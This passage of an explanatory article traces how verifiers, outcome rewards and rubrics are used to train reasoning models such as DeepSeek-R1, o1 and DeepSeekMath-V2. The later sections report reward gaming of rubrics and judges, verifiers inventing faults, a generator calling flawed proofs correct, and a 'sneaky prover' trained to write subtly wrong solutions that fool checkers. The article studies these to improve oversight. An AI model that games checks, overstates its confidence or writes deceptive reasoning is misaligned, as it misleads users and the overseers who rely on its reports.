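The main obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and a single step of reasoning may contain dozens of them. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. The search also depended on the value model at every step, and DeepSeek could not train one that was accurate enough on partial solutions for the loop to keep improving. As with process rewards,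 the method helped a finished model answer questions but failed as a way to train a better one.

### What the base model had already read

DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so R1-Zero's results don't show that answer checks can create reasoning from nothing. DeepSeek acknowledged that this training enabled the base model to write plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some web pages in the training data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek said it had not included on purpose. These answers may still have taught the base model something about how a capable model lays out a solution. If OpenAI's work on process supervision had shaped any of them, R1-Zero inherited a little of that influence indirectly, though nobody has measured how much.

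An earlier experiment addresses part of this objection. Before o1 came out, and so before any of its output was on the web, DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Qwen2-Math-7B's training data could still have included text from older OpenAI models, but those models did not usually write long reasoning with corrections in it.

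DeepSeek's success with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math model fits awkwardly with the company's earlier results. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME problems. As their answers got longer, they became repetitive. Only models with at least 32 billion parameters made large gains, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a capable base model. The paper does not reconcile these results, but Qwen2-Math had specialized in mathematics, which may have made up for its size.

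Even at 32 billion parameters, imitating R1 worked better than reinforcement learning. A Qwen model of that size scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A model of the same size scored 72.6% after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on solutions R1 had written, with no reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek says the method needs hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation. It found that fixed rules were reliable verifiers, as were language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. The language models work best on short answers and much less well on essays and other long writing. Both kinds of verifier require somebody to have the right answer, or a test for it, before training begins. Oversight researchers wanted verifiers for work where nobody has either, but R1-Zero didn't need them because it was trained on questions with checkable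 answers.

### Kimi k1.5 and Tülu 3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar recipe in the same week of January 2025, also with no process rewards, value model or tree search (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi k1.5*). That two companies settled on this design at about the same time makes it less likely that DeepSeek's failure with process rewards was due only to its own engineering.

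Moonshot used a learned model to check math answers because a fixed rule may not recognize a correct answer written in a different form, such as an unsimplified expression. A checker that gave only a score was right 84.4% of the time, while one that reasoned in writing first was right 98.5% of the time. This gap matters a lot when correct answers are rare. If the generator is right on 10% of its tries, and the checker errs equally often on right and wrong answers, only 38% of the answers rewarded by the weaker checker would be correct, compared with 88% for the better one.

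The paper cites McAleese and colleagues' work on CriticGPT in support of this design, which is a documented but narrow path from oversight research into the training of a reasoning model. Developers had known since 2022 that language models do better on many tasks if they reason in writing first, and comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than finding a bug that nobody has pointed out.

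Kimi k1.5 differed from R1-Zero in two other ways. Before reinforcement learning began, its developers fine-tuned it to reflect, so its self-correction did not emerge from the reward alone. They also excluded questions that a model could get right by guessing, because correct guesses earn the reward even when the reasoning is bad. STaR had the same problem with multiple-choice questions in 2022.

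Researchers now call this kind of training "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards", a name that *Tulu 3* introduced in November 2024, before either paper came out. *Tulu 3* used the method as the last stage in training a family of open models, after ordinary fine-tuning on examples and then tuning on preferences between replies. It came out with its data, code and training recipe, so anyone could have read about rewards from checked answers, and tried them, two months before R1.

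### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, attributes the model's ability to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that teaches it to use its chain of thought. It reports that accuracy kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. It doesn't mention where the reward came from.

It does mention a learned verifier, but as something added after training. On the 2024 AIME, which has 15 questions, the average results were:

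| Method | Questions solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 11.1 | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 12.5 | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers by "a learned scoring function" | 13.9 | 93% |

The last row uses the best-of-n method that Cobbe and colleagues had published three years before, with a much better generator. A version of o1 with extra training in programming used a similar scoring function, along with test cases, to choose which 50 programs to submit for each problem at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points, and OpenAI estimated that choosing at random would have scored 156. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the scoring function was trained on final answers or on step labels like those in PRM800K, or whether it was used to train o1.

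In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Lightman said that a model trained with the new method beat all his team's custom-built mathematics systems. When he read its reasoning, he saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and go back. He had thought a model that only predicts the next token would never do this. Noam Brown recalled long discussions about how to get a model to backtrack. As a baseline, the group tried letting it think for longer, and it began to backtrack and correct itself almost on its own.

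Lightman did not name the systems that the new method overtook. They probably included verifiers trained on step labels, his best-known work on mathematics. If so, his account matches DeepSeek's, in which a general method also overtook specialized tools built by the same people. However, the interview is a recollection by members of the winning project, and it does not establish whether the new method used anything from the old ones, such as data, graders or checks on the reasoning.

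The people involved are easier to trace than the methods. Lightman's group, MathGen, still had that name when Scientific American interviewed OpenAI researchers about their model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where solutions are written proofs that can't be marked against an answer key. One of the researchers, Wei, said he was on the MathGen team. OpenAI has not published an account of what the team contributed to o1.

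Outsiders guessed at how o1 was trained. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought o1 had learned from step-by-step reasoning written by people, and connected this with OpenAI's 2023 paper on process supervision. The connection is loose, since people in that paper labeled the model's steps rather than writing their own. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm and that reinforcement learning made it better at searching within its own chain of thought. This fits what Brown and Akkaya described, but it is also an inference.

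R1 is better evidence than the guesses about o1's training. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, and DeepSeek's paper lists o1 at 79.2%. However OpenAI trained o1, a developer could reach its level in mathematics without step rewards. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew said that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years and that it then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within months. Some of that speed must have come from knowing that o1 worked, but DeepSeek's test on Qwen2-Math suggests that the company was already close to the method when OpenAI announced o1.

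### How much outcome rewards can add

Once developers had copied the method, researchers began to ask whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their trained versions across several model families, sizes and training algorithms, counting how many problems each could solve in one try and in up to 256. The trained models solved more problems in one try, but the base models solved more when given 256. The researchers concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths of the trained models.

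Both results can hold at once. For example, the base model might solve problem A on 5% of its tries and problem B on 1%. After training, it might solve A on 90% of its tries and never solve B.

| | Average accuracy, one try | Average chance of at least one right answer in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who asks once, and it has lost a problem that it could once solve.

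*DeepSeekMath* had reported a milder form of this in 2024, when reinforcement learning improved the results of majority voting but not the chance that at least one of several answers was right. The reward in that work came from a learned reward model, so the limit is not unique to answer checks. The DeepSeek team suspected that part of the cause was training only on questions the model had already seen in fine-tuning.

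If the finding is right, outcome training does much the same job as a verifier in best-of-n. Both make the user more likely to receive a right answer that the model otherwise produces only occasionally. The verifier needs many samples for every question, while training is done once, in advance. The two can still be combined, because a trained model still solves more problems over many tries than on one. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems on one try, 86.7% by majority vote, and 90.0% at least once in 64 tries.

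GRPO's arithmetic suggests why models lose rare solutions. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a right one. In the other 98.4% of groups, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, while updates from easier problems keep changing it. The chance rises to 15% at a success rate of one in a hundred and to 97% at one in five. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems that the model can already solve fairly often.

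The dispute was still open in the middle of 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies that reached more favorable conclusions when they used measures that reflected the reasoning as well as the final answer. A base model may get one right answer in 256 tries by luck, so counting final answers can overstate the base model's ability. The paper also cites studies in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. It proposes sampling many answers to each training question to measure how hard the question is for that particular model, then using the results to choose and order the questions, so that the model gets a hard problem when it has some chance of producing a right answer to learn from.

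## Learned verifiers for proofs and other work without checkable answers

The checks used to train R1-Zero work only when a program can match or test the answer, and a proof has no such answer. Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes ends with the conclusion stated in the problem, so a grader has to read the argument. Essays and research reports also lack answers that a program can check.

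*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious errors. Experts can grade proofs, but according to *Proof-RM* (2026), labeling one olympiad-level question takes an expert hours and costs hundreds of dollars. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, and grading that many proofs at $100 each would cost $530 million.

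Developers who only wanted stronger models had therefore run into the problem of scalable oversight, because they needed millions of reliable judgements on work that few people could judge.

If somebody has already written a good answer, training can make use of it. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a model to compare each new answer with a reference answer, in subjects beyond mathematics and programming, and takes that model's confidence in the match as the reward. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* uses no checker and instead trains a model to reason in ways that make a known good answer, such as a written proof, more likely. Neither method helps with an open problem, which has no reference answer.

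### Verifiers that reason before they score

The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 read a solution and returned a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write out a check of the solution before judging it. The verifier then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". Because the written check varies between attempts, the Google DeepMind team could sample 32 checks and average their scores.

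Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, wrote the checks used for training. The team gave the model a correct solution to compare against and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. Without that solution, many of the checks that passed this filter were poor, because a guess at a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time.

In one test problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution overlooked the word "each" and took $10 as the price of the pair. An ordinary verifier scored this solution 0.999, while a verifier that wrote out its reasoning identified the error and scored it 0.0015. On college mathematics questions, the generator's accuracy was 47.6%. Using the ordinary verifier to choose among its solutions raised accuracy to 53.0%, and using the reasoning verifier raised it to 56.1%, although both had trained only on grade-school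 problems. A version of the reasoning verifier that answered yes or no without a written check did about as well as the ordinary verifier, so most of the advantage came from the reasoning.

Those verifiers still learned from problems with known answers. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a reward model for any kind of request. Peiyi Wang, one of the two lead researchers, had earlier led Math-Shepherd. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes criteria for each request, criticises each reply against them, and scores it from 1 to 10. In training, the model earned +1 if it gave its highest score to the reply marked best in the data, and −1 otherwise.

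The criteria mattered more than one might expect. In an early experiment, the team kept only the criteria that had led to correct judgements. Giving these to a small Google model raised its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons from 59.1% to 68.0%, while criteria it wrote for itself raised it to 64.0%. The finished 27-billion-parameter model scored:

| Method | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
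|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, same starting model | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM without its own criteria | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements added up | 71.0% |
| Same, keeping the 16 judgements a second model rated best | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% |

The ordinary reward model scored 66.7% on the benchmark of questions with checkable answers, against 63.2% for the best version of DeepSeek-GRM. Longer reasoning did not guarantee better judgement either, since DeepSeek-R1 did worse on a sample of 300 comparisons than a smaller model fine-tuned for judging. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM on picking the better reply and left its use as a training reward to future work.

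### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the checker

Ten months after rejecting learned rewards for reasoning in the R1 paper, DeepSeek trained a proof-writing model against a learned verifier, even though this meant retraining the verifier as the generator improved. The verifier judges a whole proof and lists its faults, so nobody has to divide the argument into steps.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from a website for mathematics competitions and had a reasoning model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Experts scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof and predict its score, with the reward

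format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|),

where "format" is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. Predicting 1 for a proof that an expert scored 0.5 earns 0.5.

This reward has a hole in it. A verifier that scores a bad proof 0 gets full marks even if it invented the fault it complains about. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and OpenAI relied on people to delete them. DeepSeek added a second check, which it calls meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's analyses for whether the faults were real and justified the score, and a "meta-verifier" learned to predict those grades. The verifier's reward became

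format × agreement with the expert score × meta-verifier's grade.

A correct score supported by an invented fault now earns no reward if the meta-verifier detects the invention. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that assigned these grades had also supplied part of the reward, so the improvement partly reflects how well the verifier had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly.

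The generator had a related fault. Asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. DeepSeek therefore rewarded it for both parts:

format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is 1 minus the gap between the generator's own score and the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. If the meta-verifier gives full marks wherever it can, the totals are:

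| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the generator earns 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming success. A good proof earns so much more that the generator has no incentive to fail on purpose. However, the formula does not teach a model to report how sure it is. If, by the generator's estimate, a proof will pass with probability *p* and otherwise score 0, claiming success earns 0.24*p* on average and admitting failure earns 0.24(1 − *p*), so the generator maximizes its reward by claiming success as firmly at 51% as at 99%. The formula also counts a self-assessment as accurate if it agrees with the verifier, which gives the generator no incentive to mention a fault that the verifier would miss.

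As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and expert grading became slower. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by having the verifier analyze each proof many times. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier judged several times whether the fault was real, and the majority decided. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest analyses, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, no person labelled any proofs. The team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but gives no figure.

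The method depends on repetition and on an assumption that safety researchers had used for years, that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If one analysis detects a subtle error 10% of the time, 64 independent analyses all miss it 0.1% of the time. If the detection rate is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time. An error that the model never detects will get through any number of checks. This is a concern here because the generator and verifier are closely related, since each round of generator training starts from the verifier.

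### What the proof model achieved

To solve competition problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It takes the best proofs, pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that found faults, and writes a revision for each pair. It repeats this up to 16 times or until a proof passes all 64 analyses. Experts then graded the top proofs:

| Competition | Problems solved | Points |
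|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, part of a fifth | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, small errors in the last | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Solutions to the 2024 problems had been public for many months, so some may have been in the model's training data.

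The paper also reports that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of the Chinese high-school league. But DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading, and only DeepSeek's generator had trained against it, so the expert grades are better evidence. Shao and colleagues say that when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own attempts. They give no rate for flawed proofs that passed every check.

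### Rubrics and how models exploit them

DeepSeek's three-level scoring guide is a rubric, a written list of what an answer must do to earn credit. A judge model scores the answer against the rubric, and that score becomes the reward. Developers can write rubrics for essays or advice as easily as for proofs, so rubrics are an obvious choice for work without an answer key.

The generator then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Suppose a rubric for policy essays gives a point for answering an objection. The generator can earn that point with one sentence that raises a weak objection and dismisses it, and a more detailed rubric only adds more points it can earn this way.

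DeepSeek's researchers expected that a proof might avoid the hard work by citing a published theorem that contains the result, so their rubric gives no credit for a cited result unless the proof also proves it. The instructions to the generator include the warning, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" Models that act as judges can take shortcuts too. When Liu and colleagues collected training examples by telling their model which reply was best, it sometimes skipped the real criticism, especially on reasoning tasks.

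Bhat argues that a model can game any learned verifier, and that programmed checks are better wherever a task's steps allow them. He concedes that his own method does not cover summaries or open-ended writing, whose quality is a matter of judgement and for which developers most need a rubric.

### The Olympiad systems of 2025

Four months before DeepSeek's paper, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. OpenAI has said little about how it trained its model. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), team member Sheryl Hsu said that earlier reasoning models were good at tasks that are easy to verify. She credited much of the success to "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" and to working steadily on hard problems for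 a long time, but did not say what graded the outputs.

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, who led the work, said that progress on hard-to-verify tasks first excited the team, after a period when most reinforcement learning had relied on verifiable rewards. The team chose ordinary language over Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check, because people can reason informally about more of the world than they can formalize.

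Noam Brown, a member of the team and a former mathematics student, said the proofs were beyond his ability to grade. For olympiad problems, OpenAI could still hire people who were able to check the work. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof and had to agree unanimously. Brown followed the model's progress by its wording as it worked. It often wrote "good" when it was confident and used many question marks when it was not.

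Google DeepMind's change of method was easier for outsiders to see. At the 2024 IMO, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean for its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which then computed for two to three days. In 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025), a version of Gemini worked purely in natural language, reading the official problems and writing its proofs within the 4.5-hour time limit. The company had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. Shao and colleagues cite the result as showing that a language model can verify complex proofs.

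The company was more explicit about Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind (2026) described the following February. One part writes a solution, a second looks for flaws in it, and a third revises it. The agent can also report that it has failed, which saved the mathematicians working with it from reading bad proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten research problems in FirstProof, a set that mathematicians had already solved without publishing the solutions. The same paper describes an outside team that put existing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, through a cycle of checking and revising. The team solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, far more than the models managed without the cycle. A good part of the gain therefore came from organising the checks, with no new training.

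By November 2026 several mathematics agents worked this way. OSVerify, described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), has one agent propose errors in a proof and another confirm them, the same division of labour as DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier. Danus and Ansatz each keep a growing store of established facts for later proofs to use, and *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that both add facts based on a language model's review. A false fact in the store could undermine every proof that relies on it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that such agents miss subtle gaps, particularly when they assess their own long proofs.

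### The reported "universal verifier"

Press reports suggest what may have graded OpenAI's proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, summarising a story from the technology news site The Information, says that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that automatically rates the quality of a model's answers, even in creative writing, and had used it in the IMO model. This fits what Hsu said about grading, but the account relies on unnamed sources and does not explain how the verifier works.

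Some of OpenAI's safety research is a possible source, but there is no public evidence of a connection. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to write solutions that a verifier could check, as part of the company's superalignment effort. The Decoder does not mention that work, and neither do Wei, Hsu and Brown in their two interviews. The method was also not new, since DeepMind had trained a generator against a learned verifier on school mathematics in 2022.

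### What a formal checker adds

Lean checks proofs without relying on judgement. Its core, a small program called the kernel, confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel rejects a proof that is only nearly right, and persuasive wording has no effect on it.

This matters most on hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails. If a model proves a theorem once in 10,000 tries, a learned verifier that accepts one flawed proof in 1,000 will pass about ten flawed proofs for each sound one. A formal checker would accept only sound proofs, however many attempts it checked.

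The two kinds of checking work well together. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a proof in mathematical physics that Gemini DeepThink wrote in ordinary language. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used that proof as the plan for a formal version of about 10,000 lines of Lean. The Lean kernel checked the formal version, which provided a guarantee that neither model could give by itself.

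A formal checker cannot confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a carelessly written theorem can be true for an uninteresting reason. Somebody still has to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof. Formal checking also works only on claims written in a formal language, which excludes most of what essays and research reports contain.

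In autumn 2026, AI systems began to prove major open problems, and several of the best-known proofs came with formal versions. In September, Live Science reported on OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, along with a Lean version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

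Most of the output had no such guarantee. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on October 6, and the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, estimated that about 45% had checkable proof code. Human readers or language models have to check the remaining 400 or so. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean would reject in a formal proof.

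### Whether these builders drew on oversight research

The builders' papers have some links to oversight research but depend little on it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues cite both the OpenAI study of summary critiques and CriticGPT, mainly to point out that those needed critiques or data from people and their own method did not. But they avoid human data for a reason familiar from oversight research, arguing that human-written checks will become harder and more expensive to get as models surpass human reasoning. They also tested on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside.

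DeepSeek-GRM draws most clearly on AI oversight research. Liu and colleagues credit Anthropic's Constitutional AI with introducing principles to guide language models, and their ethics statement presents the method as a way "to scale human oversight more efficiently and effectively". *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) cites *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

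The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper cites no oversight research, although its central idea closely resembles earlier work in that field. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had a model write critiques and judge whether critiques were valid. Shao and colleagues say they reached the idea through their own labelling, when they showed human graders several AI analyses of each proof and noticed that reviewing a reported fault was easier than finding one. They may have known the earlier work without citing it, but their account is plausible, because anyone grading thousands of hard proofs would want help finding the errors.

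All of this work assumes that checking can be much easier than solving. *Proof-RM* calls this the "asymmetry of verification", a phrase it takes from a 2025 source, but Leike and colleagues had built their 2018 research plan on the same observation.

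## What it costs to make reasoning checkable

Proof verifiers such as DeepSeek's have to check whatever the generator writes, but developers can also train the generator to write solutions that are easier to check. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily a person or a weaker model can follow a piece of reasoning and judge whether it is right. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be legible. OpenAI argued in 2023 that process supervision had a negative alignment tax in mathematics, meaning that it improved performance as well as alignment. A year later, its researchers found that training for legibility lowered accuracy.

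### Right answers in unreadable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training they were mostly unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

The researchers measured the effect on readers by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. In the main test, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and made more mistakes on the trained model's solutions. They made nearly twice as many mistakes, according to *OpenAI Trains AI to Explain Itself Better*, a newsletter's summary of the work. Their performance declined most on problems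 the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

Most adults could solve these problems in a few minutes without reading the solution. The time limit is a proxy for harder work that people could not do unaided, and the study did not test how good a proxy it is.

### The prover–verifier game

As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues tried a game adapted from one that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong ones that it accepts. Ideally, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every wrong solution that a model like the prover could write.

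Each round of the game has three steps:

1. The developers train a fresh copy of the verifier on solutions that they have marked right or wrong with the answer key. In the opening round these come from the starting model. In later rounds some come from the helpful and sneaky provers of every earlier round.
2. They freeze the verifier and train a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning, giving it each role half the time.
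3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones, then add both provers' solutions to the verifier's training data.

Only the solutions pass from one round to the next. The prover and the verifier train on separate halves of the problems.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above or below the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. For a score 0.8 above the average, the rewards are:

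| Role | Final answer | Score 0.8 above average | Score below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | 0.8 | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | 0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Right | −0.8 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct answer that the verifier scores low than for a wrong answer that the verifier scores fairly high. This reward puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the opposite priority, giving the lowest reward to any answer that did not fit the prover's role, such as a wrong answer from the helpful prover. The helpful and sneaky provers then wrote in such different styles that a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The verifier probably learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors, and it did not steadily become harder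 to fool.

With the reward in the table, the wrong solutions became subtler. One from the first round adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. One from round 3, about the cost of painting three rooms, correctly adds up 1,150 square feet of floor. It then divides by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, which makes four gallons instead of three. Every later line follows correctly from that mistake.

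The verifier also became harder to fool. To test this, the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each round. When the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's computation, the versions from after the first round withstood every attack for as long as the researchers ran them. A verifier pretrained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

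The method worked poorly when the size gap between the prover and the verifier was too large or too small. When the verifier was ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say better settings might have fixed both cases, but they suspect a verifier can be too weak to check anything. If so, this method would not let people supervise a system that is too far ahead of them.

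### Twenty points of accuracy

As the rounds went on, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they could check its solutions as well as the starting model's, and it solved considerably more problems than the starting model, though fewer than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

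The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge in later rounds, which suggests that errors that fool a small model can also fool people. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved or tired. The game also produces a model with practice at writing deceptive proofs. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this model to make training material for critics, where it would do the job of the contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT.

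The game needs an answer key in every round, so it works only where a developer could train for correctness directly. Its value for oversight depends on whether the model also writes legible solutions to questions without known answers. The researchers hoped it would but did not test this, and they used only one set of easy problems.

They also thought they might have overstated the tax. They could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but still readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose that point. The prover also had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so they suggested letting one model reason without any pressure to be readable, then training another to turn its reasoning into a clear proof.

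### A separate model to write the explanation

Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, tested this suggestion. They trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, only for right answers and then froze it. A translator reads the solver's work and rewrites it for the verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A sneaky translator, which sees the correct answer, has to write a convincing case for a different one. Training alternates between translators and verifier as in OpenAI's game. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was:

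| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. However, the gap of nearly 35 points between the ordinary game and the solver probably exaggerates the translator's benefit. Kim and Lee changed several details of OpenAI's method and stopped the ordinary game at its fourth round. They also did not let the ordinary prover reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge may have been a main cause of its low score.

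It is less clear that the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. In their sample problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The solver wrote out the last step, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator calculated the 126 and then gave 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator did the same calculation but gave 126 as the answer. Both versions show the same working, so a reader has to do the last step to know which answer is right.

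Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. They prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward does not check that it does, so a translation could justify the answer with reasoning the solver never used. A valid proof would still show that the answer is right, but readers could not rely on it to learn how the solver found the answer, or whether it guessed.

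The solver was also wrong 43% of the time. A translator that sticks to a wrong answer has to argue for it. Kim and Lee note in their proof that this gives it the same job as the sneaky translator. The only protection is a verifier that rejects the argument. Kim and Lee report the verifier's average scores but not how often it accepted a wrong answer.

### Readable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

These experiments measured the tax on small problems and with special training. DeepSeek's figures show what happened when a company tried to make a large reasoning model readable. R1-Zero learned only from checked results, while R1 began with several thousand readable examples. The table shows R1's results during training, with R1-Zero's for comparison, on two mathematics contests (AIME and the Chinese national high school olympiad), graduate-level science questions and programming.

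| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |

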